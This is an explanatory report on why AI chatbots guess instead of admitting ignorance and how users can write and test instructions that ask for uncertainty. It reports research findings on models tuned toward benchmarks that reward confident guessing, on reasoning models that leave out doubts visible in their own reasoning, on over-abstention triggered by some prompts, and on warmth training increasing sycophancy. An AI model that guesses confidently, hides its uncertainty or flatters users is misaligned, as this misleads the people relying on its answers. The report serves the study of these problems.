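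Full Fact judged the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency covers expressing uncertainty, citing good sources and separating fact from opinion, so a chatbot could score fairly well on it while hedging badly.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes gave old information as if it were current, or missed a change in policy. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. That answer may be right for most users, since most live in England, but a user in Scotland gets the wrong rule and no hint that another might apply.

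Repeating the questions on different days can reveal that a confident answer has changed, which a person who asks only once can't see. Such changes often indicate low internal confidence, though a model update or new web search results could also cause them. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases. With 22 questions, the benchmark is better for identifying types of mistakes than for estimating how often they occur.

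Other tests of chatbots on public information had similar results. Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation even after the charity had published a correction, so a chatbot may not use a good source even when one exists. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on questions about government services and found them generally accurate, but with a "long tail" of answers that were significantly wrong. Users may be least prepared for these after several good answers in a row.

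Comparing results from AA-Omniscience and Full Fact's benchmark can't show how a consumer app changes how often a model abstains. The two benchmarks ask quite different questions, and Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience with its own prompt and without search or other tools. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the same model in the app and through the API, with web search and personal settings off. Any difference in abstentions would then probably come from the company's system prompt or other parts of the product.

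### Why models have gaps to guess at

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known explanation of why models guess. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each main stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of existing text. It can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, since birthdays follow none.

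Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Producing is at least as hard, because a model that could reliably produce true birthdays could also be used to recognise them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging them. They also derive an estimate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true.

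That explains why a model has gaps in its knowledge after the first stage, but not why a finished assistant guesses when it could avoid errors by saying "I don't know". The second part of the argument is about what happens when companies refine the model and measure the results.

### How tests reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a birthday picked at random.

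Naru News simulated this with 10,000 birthday questions and two programs that each knew 3,000 of the answers. One abstained on the rest and scored 3,000. The other guessed the rest at random and scored 3,023, so it would rank higher despite giving 6,977 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and the marking guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented facts. The researchers argue that companies tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models guess, like students taking an exam where a blank never scores higher than a guess. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because the tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

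Their remedy is to charge for errors. A test picks a confidence threshold $t$ and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their own formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it gains 0.6 points. This is the same threshold rule as the one for hedged answers under OpenAI's ranking.

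Which model scores best can depend on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. In September 2026, on the older AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right with a 15% hallucination rate, and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a 51% rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct, so about 7.5% of Argon's replies were wrong and 19% of Astra's.

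| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 | 63 |
| 1 point (the published score) | 42 | 43 |
| 3 points | 28 | 6 |

Astra is the better choice for a quiz player, and Argon is better for someone for whom an error would do serious harm. The last row is a little unfair to Astra, because the prompt didn't mention a 3-point penalty and Astra might have abstained more if it had. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold so that a model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be.

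The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish that these tests cause much of the guessing in real assistants, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. The 2026 results also suggest that companies have plenty of freedom over how often their models guess. Google and OpenAI compete on many of the same tests, yet on version 1.1 Argon's hallucination rate is 4% and GPT-6 Astra's is 50%.

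Scoring has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall ranking called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate on the same test makes up another 5%. The 5% weight affects scores more than its size suggests, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not get right. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, guessing on one more question instead of declining to answer improves the index only if the guess is more than about 77% likely to be right.

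### What training rewards

Training can reward guessing directly, whereas test scores influence a model through the choices of the people who build it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Someone comparing "It was 1952" with "I think it was 1952, but I'm not certain" may well prefer the first, especially if they have no time to check the date. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence, because the reward for sounding confident doesn't depend on being correct. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues found that the preference data used in training was biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

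Training on human preferences doesn't always reduce abstention, however. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question improved in the first stage, which used example replies, and in the second, which used preferences, though it got worse on questions with missing background. Abstention then fell in the third stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

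The third stage fits Kalai and colleagues' argument well. A reward for checkable answers works like an exam with no penalty for errors, except that the model trains directly on the marks. If every training problem has an answer, the model also gets no practice in recognizing problems that have none. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this clear-cut reward is the cause, though they didn't test other rewards.

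They found a similar effect in two models that other developers had trained further for reasoning, or working through a problem in writing before answering. On average, the two models abstained 24% less often than the versions they started from, and the drop appeared even on maths and science questions. Letting one of them reason at greater length made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and on one set of questions made it worse. When a question left out numbers needed to answer it, the model often invented them.

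The written reasoning frequently contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had some internal information about whether a problem could be solved, but failed to say when it couldn't be. So in some cases, a model that gave a wrong answer in a confident tone had signs of the problem but had not been trained to report them.

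### Models that never had feedback

If training on human ratings were the only reason assistants guess, models without that training should admit ignorance more readily. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using eight small models that had been through only the first stage of training. They trained one themselves on Classical Chinese texts, and the others had learned from English or Japanese.

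The researchers first checked whether the models could tell real history from invented history. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model rates text as less likely. In the Chinese model, perplexity was 2.4 times as high for invented events as for real ones, and 4.2 times as high when a real person did something invented, as when the poet Su Shi passes his imperial examination and presents the art of flying. Six of the eight models showed a clear difference between real and invented events.

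None of the eight models expressed that difference in words. The Chinese model used phrases such as "I do not know" more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3% of the time) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned the habit. Chen and colleagues call the difference only suggestive, because it comes from successive copies of a single model.

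These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that raters did not create the tendency to guess. A model without later training already makes up fluent answers to unfamiliar questions because it imitates the text it learned from. It has to learn when to say "I don't know" through later training, which can fail to teach this or partly undo it.

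### A "can't answer" pathway in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic studied the internal workings of one of its Claude models and found a pathway that produced "I don't know". According to Naru News, the pathway was on by default, but a second signal, which stood for something like "known", switched it off when a question contained a name the model recognised. The model therefore answered a question about a famous basketball player but declined one about a person it had never come across.

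This arrangement can fail because a model may recognise a name without having the answer. When Anthropic asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. His name was familiar enough to switch off the pathway, so the model guessed a title. Anthropic's researchers think at least some hallucinations happen this way.

The first stage of training probably didn't create this pathway on its own, because none of Chen and colleagues' models learned to admit ignorance. More likely, later training taught the model to decline, with familiarity as a rough guide to when. The finding concerns one model from 2025, and newer ones may work differently.

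This suggests that any test of abstention could usefully include obscure facts about famous people, such as how much rent Beethoven paid in 1805. Such questions are harder for a model like this than questions about obscure people, because an unfamiliar name leaves the pathway on.

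## Writing an instruction that asks for uncertainty, and testing it

People who want an assistant to admit doubt often write a custom instruction, and many copy one from a stranger. For *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 128 custom instructions that people had shared over two years in Reddit forums about ChatGPT, Claude and their makers. They call this "prompt sharing folklore" because users pass the instructions on out of trust and nobody has measured whether they work.

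One recipe told ChatGPT to reply "I don't know" about anything beyond its "knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". Anyone who copies it today is telling a much newer model to withhold several years of knowledge. Another included the line "temperature: 0.2", but temperature is a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, and typing a number into an instruction doesn't change it. Many users wanted less caution and wrote lines such as "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level".

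Clark and colleagues, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, describe the choice behind these requests as a trade-off between error, which is ending up with a false belief, and ignorance, which is missing a true one. They place each user on a scale from 0 to 1. A user near 0, perhaps a biographer of Rued Langgaard, wants as little false information as possible, even if that means fewer answers. A user near 1, perhaps a quiz player, wants as many answers as possible. The instruction "If you don't know, say so" doesn't specify where the user falls on this scale.

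They found no setting for this preference in OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, and no way to verify that an assistant had followed a preference stated in words. They propose separate controls for uncertainty, citations and similar matters, with notes on each reply showing how the controls affected it. Without such tools, users have to test their instructions themselves. It helps to know first what each kind of instruction tends to do, especially whether it changes when the model abstains or only how its answers sound.

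### "Say so if you don't know"

The simplest instruction tells the model that it may decline to answer, and it can have a very large effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, with a prompt that told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91%.

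Good judgement can't explain most of that increase. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. If a model at the bottom of that range answered 9% of the questions and got them all right, it still withheld right answers to another 26%. The added line therefore caused over-abstention on at least about a quarter of the questions, possibly in part because it allowed only two kinds of reply and left no room for "I think it was 1952".

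*Dr. No* (2026) found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. On one test, an instruction to abstain made the models much better at declining unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. On another test, the average score improved, apparently because the models had become more cautious about everything. *Dr. No* calls this kind of prompt a "coarse global control".

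In *Can you prompt LLMs to admit when they don't know the answer?* (2025), the programmer Anthony Shaw told GPT-4o to reply with a shrugging emoji if it didn't know the answer. He then asked for a ten-line program to calculate tides in three places. GPT-4o replied with the emoji, whereas without the instruction it had written a program that ignored the location. Shaw thought the emoji was the better reply, since tides are hard to calculate, and GPT-4o still wrote a good program for an easier task. But someone who wanted a rough first draft of the tide program would have got no code. Shaw tried only a few prompts, so his test illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how common it is.

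Large models can have the opposite problem. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, explicitly allowed 11 leading models to answer "I don't know", but the models typically did so less than 1% of the time. The questions were different from Moon's, so the two results don't conflict, but together they mean that nobody can predict the instruction's effect on a model without trying it.

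### A stated threshold or penalty

An instruction can also state how cautious to be, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. It can give a threshold ("answer only if you are at least 75% sure") or the matching penalty ("a wrong answer loses 3 points"). In principle this is the best form, because it specifies how the user weighs a wrong answer against no answer.

In Moon's experiment, the threshold made almost no difference. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, the models abstained 5.5 points less often at the higher threshold. On 40% of the questions, one version made decisions that no fixed estimate of its chances of being right could explain, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

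To check whether the models understood the rule but couldn't tell how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them the probability. The prompt showed a candidate answer, gave its chance of being correct (for example, 70%), and asked whether to give it or abstain. In that example, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and leading models are far larger.

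Larger models respond more to such instructions, but not reliably. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%, although a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, which is already above that threshold.

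The wording that worked for GPT-4o barely worked for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34% above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. An instruction copied from a user of a different assistant may fail only because of its phrasing.

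Stating a penalty for wrong answers has worked no better. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximise their score on school maths, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models almost never declined to answer, and their error rate stayed roughly flat, typically above 10%. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question (0.9 − 10), whereas declining every question would score 0. Models built for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others.

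All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the large differences in abstention between today's leading models suggest that companies have since changed how they train for it. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that the solution lies in training. When they trained a small model with a 10-point penalty for errors, its wrong answers on hard maths problems fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. They also trained a model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly.

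Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Their software gets an answer, estimates confidence in it separately, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too low. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. The confidence estimate still has to suit the questions. When Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than adding the "I abstain" line.

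### A percentage

When asked for a percentage, a model usually still gives its answer and adds a number, so the user can decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Tao and colleagues also compared three prompts on SimpleQA. The first only asked the question, the second also told the model to hedge when unsure, and the third asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table gives calibration error in percentage points and, as "sorting", the chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one.

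| Model | Measure | No instruction | Request to hedge | Request for a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Calibration error | 47 | 47 | 43 |
| | Sorting | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Calibration error | 54 | 20 | 49 |
| | Sorting | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-nano | Calibration error | 61 | 33 | 36 |
| | Sorting | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The best request depended on the model. GPT-5's scores were far too high but helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, while asking it to hedge achieved very little. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were useful, but its scores didn't help with sorting. Some of the improvement in sorting may again come from extra abstentions, which count as zero confidence. Newer models have replaced all three, so the table doesn't show which form to use now, but it's a good reason to try both.

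A model's percentages may also have little to do with whether it abstains. In a second message, the small models in Moon's study were asked how likely their answer was to be right. They had answered only 6 percentage points more often when that figure was above the threshold in their instructions than when it was below. A user who wants a cut-off of 80% would probably do better to ask for a percentage with every answer and ignore answers below 80%, after checking that the percentages reflect how often the answers are right.

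### Hedges in ordinary words

In *MetaFaith*, the most thorough study of requests for hedging, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,000 questions from each of ten sets. They measured faithful expression, meaning how well a model's wording matched its own confidence, so wrong answers could still score well.

To score a reply, Gemini 2.0 Flash split it into separate claims and rated how decisive each one sounded. The model under test then answered the same question 20 more times, and Gemini checked how many of those answers supported each claim. Scores used the standard faithfulness scale, on which an assistant that never hedges gets about 0.5.

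Gemini's ratings of decisiveness correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, so small differences between scores don't mean much. Liu and colleagues also left out replies in which the model declined to answer, which made up at most 5% of the total. Their results therefore describe how answers sound and don't show whether a prompt makes a model abstain at better times.

With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Most answers were highly decisive even when the model's internal confidence was low. The researchers tried four plain requests, including a direct instruction to express uncertainty and one to express it as a human would. Picking the best request for each model and question set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording mattered little, and no single request was best for every model.

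More elaborate prompts helped a bit more than a plain request. Liu and colleagues tried 12 techniques on five models, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions and promised rewards. The best of them raised the score by up to 0.08 over a plain request, and none worked in every setting.

They then developed prompts they call MetaFaith, a name that refers to metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote system prompts that told a model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of phrases for expressing it. These raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and up to 0.24 compared with a plain request, with little change in accuracy. Human annotators preferred the MetaFaith replies to replies to the plain request 83% of the time.

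Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the prompt separately on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Ranges in the table show where prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude had slightly different results.

| Model | Plain request | Example hedges only | "You sense your uncertainty" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
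| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

They conclude that the part about sensing uncertainty is crucial. The table supports a weaker claim, because each part alone produced at least half of the improvement in every model. A user who would rather not tell a chatbot that it is highly self-aware can get much of the benefit from a short list of example phrases.

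### Whether MetaFaith works on newer models

Two papers from 2026 tried the approach again, and both got less encouraging results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* gave a MetaFaith prompt to reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. The prompt made their answers more accurate but had almost no effect on faithfulness under any of the three methods used to estimate internal confidence. However, the researchers scored the steps of the written reasoning, so the prompt might still improve the faithfulness of the final answer, which is all that most users read.

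*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* asked whether a model's different hedges stand for different levels of internal confidence. A model might say "perhaps" when it is more confident than a person would be, but that wouldn't matter much if "perhaps" reliably meant something different from "probably". The researchers worked out each model's average internal confidence for each phrase and measured how far apart those averages were. The spread was small in all 13 models they tested. It was 16% of the average for GPT-5 and only 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

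A MetaFaith prompt, tested on four of the models, reduced the spread further. In Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 22% to 15%, and in Llama 3.1 8B from 29% to 13%. This suggests that the prompts change a model's style more than they improve its access to its own uncertainty. It doesn't plainly contradict the 2025 result, though, because the same prompts can make hedges better match human readers' expectations.

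In the same paper, models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order from one set of questions to another, but mostly because unhedged answers stood apart from the rest. When the researchers left those answers out, the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order every time. So the presence of a hedge may be informative, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is much less so. An instruction that defines five grades of doubt probably asks for more precision than the model has.

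None of the models that received a MetaFaith prompt in these two papers is newer than 2025.

### A follow-up question

A user can also wait for the answer and then ask what the model is unsure of. Asking afterward can't cause over-abstention in the first reply, because the model has already answered. There is little evidence on this approach, and most of it is indirect.

One of the 12 techniques that Liu and colleagues tested had the model answer and then revise its answer to express uncertainty better. Compared with a plain request, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.59 to 0.63 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It made no difference to the score of Llama 3.1 70B and lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.58 to 0.53.

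Moon asked the small models in a new conversation whether an answer they had given earlier was correct, and measured their confidence from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If the models had used this check to choose which questions to decline, they would have withheld about 7 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions, with a plausible range of 1 to 12. However, chat users can't see those probabilities.

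The tone of the follow-up also affects how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) studied models that answer from search results. When the results didn't settle a question and a user insisted on a particular claim, abstention rose by 41 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and by 21 points in Qwen3.5, but hardly changed in Gemma. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of these replies may only have meant "I can't confirm that". A confident earlier statement by the assistant had the opposite effect, lowering Gemma's abstention by 32 points.

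A neutral question, such as "Which part of that answer are you least sure of?", therefore seems better than "Are you sure?" or "Please confirm". For an important fact, it's also worth asking again in a new conversation, where the assistant's earlier confidence can't influence its answer.

### Choosing a form

| Form of instruction | Effect on when the model abstains | Effect on how answers sound |
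|---|---|---|
| "Say so if you don't know" | From almost none to far too much, depending on the model and wording | Little, unless it also mentions hedging |
| Threshold or penalty | The instruction may have an effect, but the number itself has little | Little |
| Percentage | Probably small | Adds a number, which is useful for some models only |
| Hedges in words | Probably small | Clear improvement in older models, doubtful in reasoning models |
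| Follow-up question | None on the first answer | Mixed results |

For most people, a reasonable place to start is asking the assistant to hedge when it's unsure and to abstain only as a last resort. The instruction might read: "Give your best answer. If you're unsure of a particular fact, say which one, and use a phrase like 'I think' or 'probably'. If you could only guess, say 'I don't know'." This keeps the doubtful answers that turn out to be right, and it doesn't depend on a number that the model may ignore. Nobody has tested this exact wording, so it still needs testing.

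### Auditing instructions with another AI

*Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) presents a tool that automates some of the testing. The user supplies a custom instruction, and a second model, the auditor, holds conversations with the assistant and looks for cases where it breaks the instruction. The auditor can adapt its questions as it goes, and it flags suspicious conversations for a person to check.

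They tried it on instructions from the Reddit collection. After removing role-play requests and attempts to get around safety rules, they had 65 instructions about how to find or present information. GPT-5 Mini, the auditor, held an average of 2.26 conversations with GPT-5 Chat, the assistant, for each instruction.

According to the body of the paper, the auditor flagged 84.6% of the instructions at least once. The abstract gives 86.4% and describes it as a share of conversations. One figure may be a typo with two digits swapped, but either way the auditor found something to report in more than four out of five cases.

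People were much less convinced. Two expert annotators read the flagged conversations, and both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of them. At least one saw a violation in 48.1%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.38, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which counts as only fair. (The paper also puts their simple agreement at 61%, though the other two shares imply about 74%.)

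If two experts often disagree about whether an assistant followed an instruction, the instruction is part of the problem. "Express appropriate uncertainty" leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. "Say which fact you're unsure of" is easier to check, because the reader only has to see whether the reply identifies a fact.

The confirmed violations had some common causes. Complicated instructions often failed, such as one to give short replies to questions in parentheses and full replies to everything else. GPT-5 Chat also prioritized the latest message over the standing instruction. One user had asked for concise replies, but the model wrote three paragraphs when the auditor requested them. Most users may want that, but a standing request to flag doubts could be overridden in the same way, so it's safer to repeat the request when a particular answer matters.

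Some flags were unfair. In one case, the auditor got GPT-5 Chat to break an instruction to use Australian spelling by explicitly asking for American spelling. Many of the instructions were about formatting, and the researchers entered them as system prompts instead of using ChatGPT's own settings. The 22.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails to follow a request for uncertainty. Offscript is most useful as a quick way to find weak points in an instruction before testing it properly.

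### A before-and-after test

A proper test involves asking the same questions with and without the instruction and counting the results. Suppose someone collects 200 questions like the ones they usually ask, all with known answers. They ask the assistant each one in a new conversation with memory off, then repeat all 200 with "If you don't know, say so" in their custom instructions.

| | Default | With the instruction |
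|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 105 |
| Wrong | 70 | 35 |
| Abstained | 10 | 60 |
| Share of questions attempted | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 63% | 75% |

With the instruction, accuracy on attempted questions rises from 63% to 75%. The number of wrong answers halves, falling by 35, but the user also gets 15 fewer right answers.

Whether that's a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention nothing and an error costs $k$ points, the instruction changes the total by

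$$35k - 15$$

This is positive when $k$ is more than about 0.43. On a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, $k$ is 0 and the user loses 15 points. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the user gains 20 points. For drug doses, where an error might do 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user gains 335 points. The threshold formula for a single answer gives the same cutoff, because only 30% of the 50 extra withheld answers were right, and an answer with a 30% chance of being right is worth giving only if $k$ is below about 0.43.

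Abstentions can also inconvenience the user, who may have to look up the answer elsewhere. If we deduct a fifth of a point for each one, the 50 extra abstentions lower the score by 10 points, and the instruction is worth having only when $k$ is above about 0.71.

Test results should include the share of questions attempted along with the accuracy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but it isn't necessarily better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

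Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random also reduces errors. In the invented test, dropping 50 of the 190 default answers at random would remove about 18 wrong answers and 32 right ones. Errors would fall from 70 to 52, but accuracy on attempted questions would stay at 63%. The instruction removed 35 wrong answers and 15 right ones, so the assistant chose which questions to decline considerably better than chance.

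The totals can hide changes in individual answers. The assistant may have declined 25 questions that it had got right but also corrected 10 that it had got wrong, which would again leave 105 right answers. Comparing the two runs question by question would reveal this and show which right answers the user has lost. Losing fifteen answers matters less on a subject the user knows well than on one they know nothing about.

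### Repeating the test

A single run of each version isn't enough, because a model can answer a question on one occasion and decline it on another. Shaw saw this happen during a live demonstration. If we treat the two runs as separate random samples, the 12-point improvement in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. The loss of 15 right answers is even less certain, and could plausibly be anything from a loss of 34 to a gain of 4. The instruction probably improved accuracy, but one run of each version can't establish how many right answers were lost, if any. Comparing the two versions question by question usually narrows these ranges.

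A practical solution is to run each version five times. Comparing the default runs with one another first shows how much the results vary by chance. If the number of right answers in those runs varies between 112 and 127, a drop of 15 in a single run is weak evidence that the instruction reduced accuracy. If all five runs with the instruction fall between 100 and 108, the loss is probably real. Repeated runs don't make up for a narrow choice of questions, though. A test with 200 questions about composers can't show how the instruction affects answers about tax.

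An instruction should be tested on different questions from the ones used to choose its wording. Someone who tries 20 versions on the same 200 questions will probably find one that looks good by luck. They can avoid this by picking the best version on 100 questions and reporting its results on the other 100.

An instruction that asks for hedges needs a slightly different count, because the assistant may attempt just as many questions as before. The count should compare how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant still gets 120 right and 70 wrong, and hedges 20 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 23% of the unhedged ones, so a user who checks only the hedged answers will find most of the errors. If it had hedged half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones,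 37% of both hedged and unhedged answers would be wrong, and the hedges would not help the user decide which answers to check.

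## How tone, length and persona settings change expressed confidence

Some settings change how sure an assistant sounds without mentioning uncertainty. A user who asks for short answers may get "1952" where the assistant would otherwise have written "I think it was 1952". A friendly style or a persona (a character or role that the prompt gives the model) could have a similar effect.

Tone, length and persona settings can change how confident a response sounds by removing the hedge from an answer or by changing the answer itself, for example by making the model agree with a mistake it would otherwise have corrected. Most experiments on these settings count wrong answers, so they are better evidence that the settings change answers than that they remove hedges.

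### Short answers

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested the effect of asking for brevity in a system prompt. They turned joking forum posts and stories from satirical websites such as The Onion into serious-sounding questions. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In a sample wrong answer, the model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

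The researchers ran 876 such items in English, French and Spanish on 17 models. In 446 of them, the prompt included a request for a short answer, such as "in a few words". The rest had a neutral prompt or none. A model passed if it didn't present the joke as fact, and three of the tested models judged the answers by majority vote.

Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did clearly worse when the prompt asked for a short answer, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no clear effect, but with about 440 answers in each group, the study could easily have missed a drop of five percentage points. Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which may behave differently because they can work through a question before giving a short reply.

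Their explanation is that brevity can suppress the nuance or justification a model needs to reject a false claim. They didn't test this, and their marking rules count against the simplest version of it, that a short reply has no room for a correction. The judges accepted a reply that the model knew of no such event, and "No such event" is three words. Some of the questions were also sensible, and only the satirical answer was absurd. The judges accepted any other answer to those questions, so the model had nothing to correct.

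The model may also supply a name or a date because a request for "a few words" suggests the user expects one. A tester could check this by comparing "Answer in a few words" with "Answer in a few words, or write 'no such event'". If the second version removed most of the errors, the expected form of the answer would be a better explanation than its length.

In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a reminder to be concise turned some fully correct answers into partly correct ones, mainly by cutting supporting detail. Such a reminder could easily remove words like "probably" too, although this result concerns how complete the answers were, not how confident they sounded.

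Longer answers can be less accurate. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers containing invented facts tend to be longer than correct ones. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and picked out 115 on which small models had beaten large ones. Asking large models for brief answers to those problems raised their accuracy by 26 points. Hakim's explanation is that long answers had given them more chances to make mistakes.

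That figure probably overstates the benefit. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so many other changes to the prompt might have helped too. The problems also came from tests in which every question has an answer, so the models never had to point out a false premise in a short reply.

Brevity therefore seems riskiest when the question may contain a mistake. A user who wants short answers could write, "Keep answers short, but don't cut words like 'probably', and tell me if my question is based on a mistake." The last two requests add only a few words to each answer. They are a guess based on Phare's results, so they need a before-and-after test like any other instruction.

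### Training a model to be warm

A company can make a model warmer through further training or by adding a prompt, and the evidence differs for each. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied mainly further training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users' beliefs, whether or not they are true.

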